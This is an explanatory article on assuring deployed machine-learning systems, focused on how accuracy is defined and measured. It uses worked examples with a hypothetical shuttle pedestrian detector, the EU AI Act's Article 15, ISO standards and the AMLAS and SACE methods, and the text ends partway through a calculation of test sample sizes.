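# Accuracy, adaptability, autonomy and competence in the assurance of deployed machine-learning systems

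## What assurance is and what it says about a deployed system

Assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that a system has a stated property, for example that a braking system is safe or that a vehicle detects pedestrians. Engineers were doing this for aircraft and nuclear plants long before cars had neural networks. Machine-learning systems are harder to assure because their behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by a programmer, so nobody can tell from the design what such a system will do with an input that was not in its training data. Four properties recur in the standards, laws and guidance for these systems: accuracy, adaptability, autonomy and competence.

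The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for engineers who assure robots and autonomous systems, defines assurance as "justified confidence in a property". *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, calls for grounds for confidence that a whole system, used within its defined scope, will do its job throughout its life without bringing unacceptable risks. Assurance in either sense is not a guarantee, as the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) states in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021). Dstl also ties the amount of assurance needed to exposure, so a few machines that run for a short time need less than a large fleet of airliners that flies for years.

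### A claim and its parts

The town shuttle in this example is invented, as are all its figures. It drives slowly, uses a learned detector to spot pedestrians, and has a remote operator who can step in. Every encounter with a pedestrian falls under exactly one of three conditions.

| Condition | Share of pedestrian encounters | Share of those encounters in which the detector misses the pedestrian |
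|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80% | 0.1% |
| Darkness | 15% | 1% |
| Heavy rain | 5% | 4% |

Suppose the company that runs the shuttle makes this claim:

> For the next six months, the detector now installed has at most a 2% chance of missing a pedestrian the shuttle encounters in darkness. We are 95% confident of this.

The property is the chance of a miss, and the threshold is 2%, which leaves some room above the 1% in the table. The conditions are darkness, this town's streets and this version of the detector. If the claim didn't state them, the company could run all its tests in daylight. The period is six months. A claim with no end date would still stand after the town had replaced its street lamps, even though the tests were run under the old lighting.

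The confidence figure describes the testing, not the detector. At 95% confidence, a detector whose real miss rate is above 2% would pass the test at most one time in twenty. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) quotes a definition with the same two parts from the 2019 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, the international vocabulary standard for assurance. The standard defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on both the values of a clearly defined property and the uncertainty about whether the values stay within their limits.

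Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, drafts a comparable claim for a customer-support chatbot. The company should accept a version of the service only if the 95% upper bound on the chance of a serious failure in one billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5% (a made-up threshold). The claim holds for a described population of customers and expires after a stated period. Zhao names the unit, one conversation, because failure rates per reply, per conversation and per hour are different quantities. The shuttle's unit is one encounter with one pedestrian, and counting camera frames instead would give a different number for the same drive.

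### From the claim to an assurance case

A claim about a system is only as strong as the evidence for it. Dstl sorts this evidence by whether it comes from the development process or from the product itself. Process evidence covers how the developers collected their data, who checked the labels and whether the team followed its own procedures. Product evidence is mostly test results and records from use. Dstl also wants people to try to make the system misbehave, and it suspects that anyone who has found no negative evidence has not looked hard enough.

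Test results need interpreting, too. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) works through a small argument about a learned cone detector. On test data the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall (the share of cones found) of 95.66%. With that many cones, the formula for converting the counts into a degree of confidence gives very little uncertainty (0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1). The researchers then add more uncertainty by hand, because a large sample doesn't show that the dataset was good. That seems right, since ten thousand more images from the same sunny afternoon would reduce the calculated uncertainty further without showing how well the detector works in rain.

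An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, in a stated context. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), part 2 of the same series, is the standard for such cases. It provides for context, claims, evidence and the inferences that lead from premises to a claim. Its requirements cover the structure and meaning of a case but not the quality of its contents (IEEE, 2022, abstract), so a case with a bad argument can still conform.

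Much of the work of assurance is making vague claims testable. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for Dstl, point out that no evidence bears directly on a claim like "the system is adequately safe". An assurer has to replace it with narrower claims until each one has evidence that bears on it directly. When Bloomfield and colleagues replace "the detector has this property" with "the detector meets these requirements", they add a side claim that the requirements capture the property.

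*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) includes a pedestrian-detection example that shows how much can depend on that side claim. The example starts from a requirement that, at 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a rule that the rectangle it draws around a person must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest rectangle that holds the whole pedestrian. Engineers can measure whether the model meets that rule, but somebody still has to argue that a rectangle 10% too wide is good enough for braking.

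Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. For the shuttle, it might be a log of many missed pedestrians on one unlit street. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. If the testers drove at night only in June, the claim about darkness may still be true, but the evidence for it covers less of the year than it seemed.

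### Component and system, development and deployment

The claim above concerns only the detector, which is a component. A component here means the trained model, and the system is the model together with its hardware, other software, operators and procedures. Hawkins and colleagues also count the computing platform as part of the component. They hold that safety considerations are meaningful for a model only within its wider system and the setting in which people use it.

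*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), for example, presents a complete safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, for a learned pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. When the radar picks up an object, the software passes the camera image to the detector only if a collision is less than four seconds away. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and simple rules check whether the detection is physically plausible. If both checks pass, the car brakes. Even with a flawless detector, the car would not brake for a pedestrian the radar had missed, and the checks meant to prevent false braking could overrule a correct detection.

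The system also includes people. Borg and colleagues reason that the driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can do nothing if it brakes suddenly for one who isn't there. On the shuttle, the human fallback is the remote operator. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to consider such fallbacks when deciding how much to demand of the model. Engineers must also consider automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine too readily, which may make an operator a less reliable fallback after a thousand uneventful trips.

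Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) work from the top down in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They start with a safety target for the whole machine, then use fault trees, diagrams of the failures that can lead to an accident, to work out what each part must achieve. For a learned classifier, the result is a limit on the probability that it misclassifies a random input.

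Deployment raises questions that development cannot settle, so Hawkins and colleagues split the argument for a component into two halves. The development half covers the requirements, the training data, and tests on images not used in training. The deployment half has to show that the model still works once engineers have installed it in the vehicle. Dstl warns that the results can change after installation because the computer on board often differs from the one used for training and may store numbers less precisely.

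Assurance work continues after a system enters service. Kapusta and colleagues hold that any declaration that a system has assurance must depend on continuing activities to maintain it. According to Zhao, a new assessment may be needed when the service changes, when people use it differently, or when assessors change how they measure failure. For the shuttle, these changes might be a software update, a new school on the route, and a new rule for what counts as a miss.

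### Operational domain and operational profile

The operational domain, which vehicle engineers usually call the "operational design domain", is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. Borg and colleagues kept SMIRK's deliberately small: single-lane rural roads, clear daytime weather, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. In these conditions, the detector must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians closer than 50 metres when the radar estimates that a collision is less than four seconds away. The safety case for SMIRK, however sound, does not support a shuttle on a dark street, because darkness is outside the domain.

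A claim can also cover only one part of the domain. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call such a part an operational slice. Their example is driving on a dry city street by day, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. The shuttle claim about darkness also concerns a slice.

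An operational profile states how often each condition in the domain occurs in use, which the domain itself does not specify. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) defines a profile formally as a division of the demands on a system into non-overlapping groups, each with the probability that a demand falls into it. The 80%, 15% and 5% in the shuttle's table are such a profile.

Software engineers have long known that a fault's effect on reliability depends on how often it causes a failure. Zhao describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's illustrative calculation, fixing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Frequency matters for learned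 models too. In an evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, and the researchers could change its estimated reliability substantially by assuming a different mix of the two. They made up those mixes for illustration. This weakness is common, because for many systems nobody has measured the actual mix of inputs.

### Where definitions come from and why they matter

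Several kinds of document define the properties that appear in claims. Quality models list the characteristics of good software so that a team can decide what to require. ISO/IEC 25010 covers software in general, and ISO/IEC 25059 extends it to AI. Borg and colleagues gave each of the eight characteristics in ISO/IEC 25010 a priority for SMIRK, rating reliability high and portability low. Terminology standards, such as ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, set out what words mean. The newest edition of 15026-1, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), does not cover how to measure or demonstrate any particular property.

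Safety-assurance methods such as AMLAS set out how engineers should build the argument and collect the evidence. Salako and Muhammad sort the related standards for road vehicles by purpose. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the sensors or algorithms aren't good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI, and UL 4600 gives assessors a structure for scrutinising the evidence. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act attach duties to system properties and determine who must fulfil them. Sector guidance, such as Dstl's, explains general ideas for people in one line of work.

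A team that takes its definition from one of these documents also settles what it must measure and, often, who has to fix a failure. Suppose a man steps into the road after dark, and a shuttle's detector registers him half a second before the shuttle reaches him. If a miss means that the detector never registered the person, this event doesn't count as a miss. The evidence for the claim is then a set of labelled images, and the model's supplier must retrain it if the miss rate exceeds the threshold. If a miss means that the shuttle did not slow down in time, the same event does count. The evidence must then come from the vehicle's logs, and the company that runs the shuttle must act, perhaps by lowering its speed at night.

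Records kept under one definition of failure can mislead assessors who use another. Salako and Muhammad study a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not in which way. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when they try to compensate by reading them pessimistically.

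The four properties are open to the same trouble, since each word has rival meanings. Put plainly:

- Accuracy is how often, or how closely, a system's results are right.
- Adaptability is how well a system can change when needs or surroundings change, whether people make the change or the system does.
- Autonomy is achieving a given goal without human intervention, although some definitions turn on who makes the decisions.
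- Competence is what a system is able to do, as distinct from what it did on particular occasions, and frameworks disagree about whether it must also meet a standard.

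## What it means for a deployed model to be accurate

Definitions of accuracy differ on what to count, and even on whether accuracy is a number, though it looks like the easiest of the four properties to define because most teams that test a model already report a number with that name. The shuttle's detector could do well under one definition and badly under another.

### Closeness to the truth

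One meaning of accuracy comes from the science of measurement. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.13 measurement accuracy*, an entry in the field's international vocabulary, defines it as "closeness of agreement between a measured quantity value and a true quantity value". A measurement with a smaller error is more accurate, but accuracy itself is not given a numerical value.

ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness, also allows accuracy to mean closeness to a value that people accept as true. NIST, the US standards agency, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, both use this wording. The wider definition helps because perfect measurement is rarely possible. Squoring, a software vendor, quotes another standard vocabulary, which defines a "conventional true value" as one that people accept, sometimes by convention, as certain enough for a given purpose. If a surveyor's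 tape measures 20 metres between a pedestrian and the shuttle, and the software estimates 22, the error is 2 metres when the tape measurement is accepted as the true value.

Other definitions do quantify accuracy. *Subcharacteristic definitions*, a list of quality terms for machine learning, defines accuracy as the size of a system's systematic and random observational error. Software that estimates how far away people are has a systematic error if it always places them two metres too far away, and a random error if its estimates scatter around the right distance. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* uses "trueness" for a method's ability to give a true result and "precision" for its ability to repeat a result.

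That ISO standard covers only results on a continuous scale, such as distances. A classifier's outputs, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", aren't on such a scale, so its accuracy in the narrow sense is usually the number of correct classifications divided by the total number.

### Functional correctness

The quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, uses a different term, functional correctness. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023) defines it as how far a product or system "provides the correct results with the needed degree of precision". Precision here means how fine the result must be. A distance estimate that is two metres out may be functionally correct if the braking software only needs the nearest five metres, and incorrect if it needs the nearest metre. A team can therefore apply the definition only after it has written down the precision it needs.

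ISO/IEC took this definition from its model for ordinary software and added a note that learned systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". A wrong result in ordinary software usually means there is a bug to fix. But ISO/IEC expects a learned model to have a certain error rate, so it wants teams to measure correctness and incorrectness carefully.

ISO/IEC prefers "functional correctness" to "performance" because "performance" is more general. This seems sensible, because a supplier who says that a new detector performs better may mean only that it runs faster, and ISO/IEC warns in its standard that a team may have to trade efficiency against correctness.

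### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets the accuracy requirement for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which predates the July 2026 amendment, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" for as long as a system is in use, but gives no figure. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define accuracy or robustness either. The preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 74* page, makes the appropriate level depend on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a level that is good enough one year might not be a few years later.

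The Act is more definite about disclosure. Providers must declare the system's accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Davenport, in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, quotes a further passage that extends this information to known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected level. Suppose these duties applied to the shuttle (the EU regulates most road vehicles under separate rules). The maker could not declare only the daylight figure, that the detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians, because it knows that darkness and rain lower that figure. It could still choose any relevant metric to report.

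The European Commission defined accuracy in its request to CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write technical standards. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) quotes the request as defining it as the "capability of the AI system to perform the task" its makers designed it for. The Commission warns the standards bodies not to confuse this with statistical accuracy, which is narrower. ICCL had complained in early 2022 that the draft law relied on accuracy metrics, which it thinks are often misleading.

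The standard that should turn this into requirements is not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission first asked for standards in May 2023 and that CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request, listed accuracy and robustness as separate items, and set a deadline of 31 August 2025, which the standards bodies also missed.

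The standards work on accuracy is hard to follow from the catalogues. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts, presents a planned "AI Trustworthiness Framework" as the answer on both robustness and accuracy. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry from the German standards body, titles Part 2 of that framework "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract is about transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg list from July, calls the same part "Transparency" and lists no part on accuracy. The committee seems to have moved accuracy to a separate part, since DIN began projects for a Part 4, "Accuracy", and a Part 5, "Robustness", on 4 August 2026. According to StandICT.eu, Part 4 will contain terminology, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector.

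A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first such standard covers quality management under Article 17. Until a harmonised standard covers accuracy, providers have to make their own case that their system's level of accuracy is appropriate.

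The 2026 amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. DIN's project on accuracy started about sixteen months before the earlier date, and previous deadlines have slipped by longer than that, so the duty could well take effect before the standard is published. A high-risk system already on the market by its date generally falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

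### A rare condition

Suppose 1% of people have a certain cancer. Davenport compares two tests for it. Test A always answers "no cancer". Test B flags everybody who has the cancer, but also 2% of those who don't. For 10,000 people, the results are:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 100 | 0 | 100 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 healthy people | 0 | 198 |
| Share of all answers that are correct | 99% | 98.02% |

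Test A has the higher share of correct answers, although it is useless. Two other metrics show the problem. Recall, the share of real cases that a test finds, is 0% for A and 100% for B. Precision, as the term is used in classifier evaluation, is the share of alarms that are real. Test B raises 298 alarms, of which 100 are real, so its precision is about 34%. Test A raises none, so its precision is undefined. Neither metric is enough by itself. For example, a test that flagged all 10,000 people would also have a recall of 100%.

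The Commission's definition rules out Test A, which lacks the capability to detect cancer. Functional correctness rules it out only if the requirements set a minimum recall. A definition based on closeness to the truth does little to rule it out, since Test A gives the true answer for 99 of every 100 people.

The shuttle has the same problem if its engineers count camera frames. If a pedestrian appears in 1% of frames, a detector that never reports anybody is right in 99% of them. The shuttle's table avoids this by counting only encounters with pedestrians. Recall is 100% minus the miss rate, so a 4% miss rate in heavy rain is a recall of 96%. But the table leaves out false alarms, so it can't be used to calculate the detector's precision. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every frame would have a miss rate of zero, even though its false alarms would keep the shuttle from ever moving.

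### Equal errors, unequal harm

Even recall and precision count errors without weighing the harm they do. Test A makes 100 errors and Test B makes 198, but all of A's are missed cancers and all of B's are false alarms that a further examination can clear up. Test B is the better choice if a missed cancer does more than 1.98 times as much harm as a false alarm. For most cancers it does far more than that, though the further examination may itself carry risks.

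How much each kind of error matters depends on the rest of the system. In the simulated braking system SMIRK, false alarms deserved a lot of attention because the driver could compensate for a miss but not for a false alarm. On the slow shuttle, a needless stop mostly annoys the passengers, while the remote operator may not react in time to a miss. The same detector, making the same errors, could therefore be acceptable in only one of these vehicles.

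Errors of the same type also differ in severity. Missing a man waiting at a bus stop 40 metres away matters less than missing a child in the road at five metres, but each counts as one miss. A team can set separate limits by distance or position, but it then needs more test data because each limit requires its own evidence.

### Cases where experts disagree

All these calculations depend on somebody knowing the right answers, which engineers call the ground truth. For many inputs, these answers are the opinions of people who looked at an image.

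In an invented example, three dermatologists label 100 photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless. They agree on 70 and split two to one on the other 30, with each doctor in the minority ten times. A team treats the majority vote as the truth. Its model matches the vote on 69 of the agreed photographs and 18 of the disputed ones, so its accuracy is 87%. If the team drops the disputed photographs, the same model's accuracy rises to about 99%.

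At 87%, the model scores slightly below the dermatologists, who each match the majority 90 times, but the comparison is unfair to the model because only the doctors' votes helped decide the majority. A fairer test would compare the model and the three doctors with the votes of other doctors.

Different definitions of accuracy give different figures. The majority vote can serve as an accepted value, and accuracy measured against it is 87%. ForHumanity (2021), a set of audit criteria, measures accuracy against the "true or absolute correct value". It requires ground truth to come from direct observation or measurement, not inference, and to be "defensible beyond reasonable doubt". On a strict reading, doctors' judgements from a photograph would not qualify, even where all three agree. The team would need biopsies, which it would probably have mainly for moles that already looked suspicious.

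JCGM notes that people sometimes take measurement accuracy to mean how closely measured values agree with one another. This removes the need for a true value. The serious drawback is that a model trained on the labels of these three dermatologists could learn a mistake they share, and its agreement with them would then count towards its accuracy.

Two people labelling the shuttle's images may see a woman pushing a bicycle equally clearly and still disagree about whether she is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Better cameras would not settle this, so somebody has to write a labelling rule. Anyone reporting accuracy needs to state the rule, because changing it can change the score even when the detector stays the same.

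In general, it seems best to report results on the agreed and disputed inputs separately, along with how often the labellers disagreed. A single figure of 87% would hide that the model almost always matches the doctors on the easy photographs and does little better than chance on the hard ones.

### Text with no single right answer

Suppose a customer tells a support chatbot that the company has charged her twice. Dozens of replies would be fine. If testers compare the chatbot's reply word for word with one reference answer, they will mark good paraphrases as errors. Defining accuracy as closeness to a true value doesn't help either, because there is no single true reply to measure from.

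Functional correctness works better here, since the requirements can break "correct" into parts. The company might require that the reply state the right refund and cite only policies that exist. Testers can check both against company records. People must still judge whether the reply is clear or tactful, and they may disagree, as the dermatologists did.

The testers must also decide what to count. If a reply makes ten factual statements and gets nine right, it scores 90% by statement. But if the tenth promises a refund of £140 instead of £14, the reply is wrong. The company will care far more about that mistake than about the other nine statements, so it is better here to count by reply and mark some errors as serious.

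The Commission's definition suits generated text fairly well because it is based on whether the system can do its job, but it doesn't include a way to measure that. Portail Qualité lists ISO/IEC 23282, a standard on evaluating the accuracy of language systems, as still under development.

### A correct output and a wrong outcome

The definitions also don't specify whether the component's result or the system's has to be correct. Suppose the shuttle's camera is two metres above a flat road and a man stands 20 metres ahead. The detector draws a rectangle exactly around him. Other software then uses the angle from the camera down to his feet, about 5.7 degrees below the horizontal, to calculate his distance.

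One night a car-wash brush knocks the camera so that it points two degrees lower. The man's feet now appear higher in the picture. The software doesn't correct for the tilt, so it calculates an angle of about 3.7 degrees and puts him 31 metres away. The detector's rectangle is still perfect, and any test that scores only rectangles would count it as correct. But the distance estimate is 11 metres too long, so the shuttle may brake too late.

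Conversely, a detector can make an error that doesn't affect the outcome. If it misses the man in one frame and finds him in the next, a few hundredths of a second later, the shuttle may stop just as well as if the detector had found him in both.

### Where accuracy ends and robustness begins

Robustness is roughly how well a system stays correct when inputs or conditions are unusual, disturbed or hostile. ISO/IEC defines it more broadly, as the extent to which a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances". The listed circumstances include unseen, biased, invalid and adversarial inputs (the last designed to make the model fail), outside interference, and environmental conditions.

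Taken literally, this wording would make a routine accuracy test a robustness test as well, leaving very little for accuracy alone to cover. "Any circumstances" includes ordinary conditions, such as a clear afternoon. "Unseen" inputs include every image in an ordinary test set, because testers choose images that the model did not see in training.

The wording is reasonable if "maintain" is taken to mean that robustness is about how much correctness changes between conditions, while accuracy is about its level, as it may be. A detector that missed 4% of pedestrians in every condition would be more robust in this sense than the shuttle's, which misses 0.1% in daylight and 4% in heavy rain. Yet it would miss more pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and no fewer in rain. This reading also makes sense of ISO/IEC's remark that robustness and functional correctness can trade off against each other.

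But a change has to be measured from a starting point, and the definition doesn't specify one. If the starting point is daylight, the shuttle's detector has a serious robustness problem, because it misses forty times as often in heavy rain. If the starting point is the town's usual mix of weather, which already includes some rain, the drop looks smaller. The defence shows that the two ideas differ, but an assessor can't use it to decide which of them a miss in the rain belongs to.

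ForHumanity separates the two more clearly by defining robustness in terms of exceptional events, attacks and extremes beyond the expected operating environment. Under this definition, heavy rain in a rainy town is a matter of accuracy, a sticker designed to fool the detector is a matter of robustness, and mud on the lens could be either. Article 15 of the AI Act draws a different line by treating adversarial inputs as a matter of cybersecurity. ISO/IEC 25059, which is under revision, currently sets no clear boundary, so anyone making a claim has to say which conditions count as ordinary.

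The choice can affect what a buyer learns, because Article 15's own duty to declare levels and metrics refers only to accuracy. A maker that treated rain as a robustness matter could leave the 4% out of its accuracy figure. The further passage that Davenport quotes should limit this, because it requires the maker to disclose foreseeable circumstances that affect either accuracy or robustness. Rain is foreseeable, but the passage leaves unclear whether the maker must give a separate figure for it.

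## From a test score to accuracy across the operational domain

Whether or not a maker has to publish a separate figure for rain, its engineers need one. Without it they can't work out how often the detector will miss people on this route, because the error rate in use is an average over every condition in the operational domain, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

> error rate in use = sum over all conditions of (frequency of the condition × error rate in that condition)

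The table shows this sum for the town's usual mix of conditions, for a test set the developers recorded mostly on fine days, and for a winter with longer nights and more rain.

| Condition | Miss rate | Usual mix | Test set | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.1% | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Darkness | 1% | 15% | 4% | 30% |
| Heavy rain | 4% | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **0.43%** | **0.175%** | **0.76%** |

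In 10,000 encounters with the usual mix of conditions, the detector misses 8 people in daylight, 15 in darkness and 20 in heavy rain. Encounters in heavy rain are one in twenty of the total but account for nearly half the misses, and the test set contains hardly any of them. The same detector therefore has a miss rate of 0.43% in use, about two and a half times the 0.175% measured in the test. In winter the rate rises to 0.76%.

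A test set with the wrong mix of conditions is still useful if the team reports each condition separately. A set with equal thirds of daylight, darkness and rain would give an overall miss rate of 1.7%, four times the rate in use, but the team can still estimate the rate in use by weighting the three separate rates by how often each condition occurs. Reweighting can't correct for test conditions that differ from the real ones. If the testers simulated heavy rain with a garden hose, the 4% miss rate may be wrong for the route.

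### From a safety requirement to a model requirement

The sum gives a rate, but someone must decide what rate is low enough. In AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring learned components, engineers derive that limit from what the whole vehicle must do. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that has to obey stop signs.

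They start with the number of missed signs that would be tolerable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the car will meet in that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. With made-up figures, one tolerable miss and 200 signs per 1,000 miles would give 0.5%. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the engineers then work out how many of those frames must contain a detection for the braking software to react. The car's top speed and its worst-case braking determine how far away the detections must begin. The result is three requirements for the component:

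- It must detect any stop sign on the car's path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- It must report a sign that doesn't exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These requirements are not specific to machine learning, so the next step is to translate them into something developers can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a common score for object detectors that runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall, precision and how well the predicted rectangles overlap the true ones. For performance, they require a score of at least 0.90. For robustness, the model must keep this score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage. That makes 1,728 combinations, though some, such as strong glare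 in thick fog, may hardly ever occur.

Translating the 1.2-metre limit into a minimum score of 0.90 can lose some of its meaning. The score contains no distances, so the engineers must calculate positions from the images and show that a model that breaks the limit would also score below 0.90. A model can also offset extra misses in its score by raising fewer false alarms. It is a little odd that Paterson and colleagues' example relies on a single threshold, since they say that one is rarely enough to define safe performance.

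The 95% requirement works only if it applies to each sign separately. A sign behind a branch is hard to see in every frame, so misses are not independent. If they were, the chance of missing a sign in ten consecutive frames would be about one in ten trillion. If the 95% applies to all frames pooled together, a detector that never sees one sign in twenty could still pass.

AMLAS includes a step that could catch such mistakes. Engineers validate the model's requirements by having domain experts review them or by simulating a vehicle whose component meets them exactly. If the simulated car drove through one stop sign in twenty, the engineers would quickly notice the problem.

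### What data and evidence AMLAS asks for

A developer can't write a rule that defines what rain looks like for a neural network, so the data has to supply much of the specification. AMLAS sets requirements for four properties of that data, including relevance, completeness and accuracy. Relevance is how well the data matches the place of use. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in the UK, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. Completeness is whether the data covers the conditions in the robustness requirement. The team finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. Accuracy here refers mainly to the labels. For instance, the rectangle around a partly hidden sign must enclose the whole sign.

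Balance, the last property, means having enough examples of each class or group. Hawkins and colleagues describe a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. Suppose such a model were wrong for 5% of men and 15% of women. Its error rate would be 5.6% on a test set with the same mix of patients, but 10% in a hospital with equal numbers of men and women.

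Balanced data helps a model learn the rare signs, but roads don't have equal numbers of every sign, so the average score on such data is not the error rate in use. The team still needs an operational profile to calculate that rate.

AMLAS divides the data into three sets. Developers train and tune models on the development data and compare candidates on the internal test data. A separate team tests a model on the verification data only after the developers consider it ready for release. The developers never see the verification data, because they could otherwise, even without meaning to, fix the model's failures on particular images and leave the general weakness in place.

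The verification team tries to make the model fail, so it collects extra hard cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. The model's overall score in verification will therefore usually be worse than its performance in use. AMLAS calls for at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, and for results that show which conditions and combinations of conditions the tests covered.

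Mathematical proof can supplement the tests. In the stop-sign example, the team models fog as a disturbance of adjustable strength and finds that the model meets its requirement up to a strength of 0.5 (an illustrative figure). The team must then argue that fog in normal operation stays below that level. This argument is essential because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, knowing that a network's answer survives a change of less than 0.06 in each pixel's value is little help in judging how it copes with rain.

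The stop-sign car is an illustration, not a field trial. Other teams have applied AMLAS to a pedestrian-braking system, a wildfire alert system and software that recommends sepsis treatment. These applications are some evidence that the process is workable, but weaker evidence that the resulting numbers are right. Paterson and colleagues list as open questions how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds.

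### Describing the domain and its edge

Engineers can only collect data for conditions that somebody has written down. AMLAS therefore starts from a description of the operating environment. Its companion method, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), explains how to produce this description, which it calls the Operational Domain Model.

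Choosing the level of detail for a domain model is hard. SACE gives the example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area. If its domain model listed only "people", it could miss differences between children and adults that affect safety, so the two need separate entries. An office robot's model should record what the walls and doors are made of, because some sensors can't detect translucent material. But every added feature multiplies the number of combinations, and eventually there are too many to analyse.

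The hypothetical shuttle's three conditions are coarse by this standard. If its detector misses children more often than adults, the 0.1% error rate for daylight is an average over both groups, and it will rise if a school opens on the route.

SACE also covers operation outside the domain. Suppose the shuttle company responds to the 4% miss rate by excluding heavy rain. The miss rate then falls to about 0.24%, but the shuttle must now recognise heavy rain and stop driving itself. If it fails to do so in a tenth of the rain encounters, the miss rate across all the encounters it handles is about 0.26%. That is still a large improvement, but it depends on the shuttle recognising heavy rain most of the time.

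Under SACE, engineers have to study what the system does as it approaches the boundary of its operational domain from inside, crosses it, approaches from outside and re-enters. The system may detect the boundary too late, report one that isn't there, or switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside". Often no sensor measures the boundary directly. One car in the guidance has a rainfall limit, and it uses the switch of its wipers to rapid as a substitute measure. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up in lighter rain than the limit, but it means the car sometimes ends autonomous operation when it could have continued safely.

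The engineers must also define a minimum risk strategy for a system that finds itself outside its domain. An underwater vehicle that has gone too deep can rise again, but a car in rain it wasn't designed for may have to pull over or hand control to a person. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver can take around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. A shuttle travelling at 20 km/h would cover nearly 200 metres in that time.

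### How many encounters without a miss

The shuttle's miss rates are invented, so they are exact. A real team has only counts, and it has to allow for luck. The simplest case is a test in which the detector never misses. If its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is under 0.1%, a detector that misses 0.1% must have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

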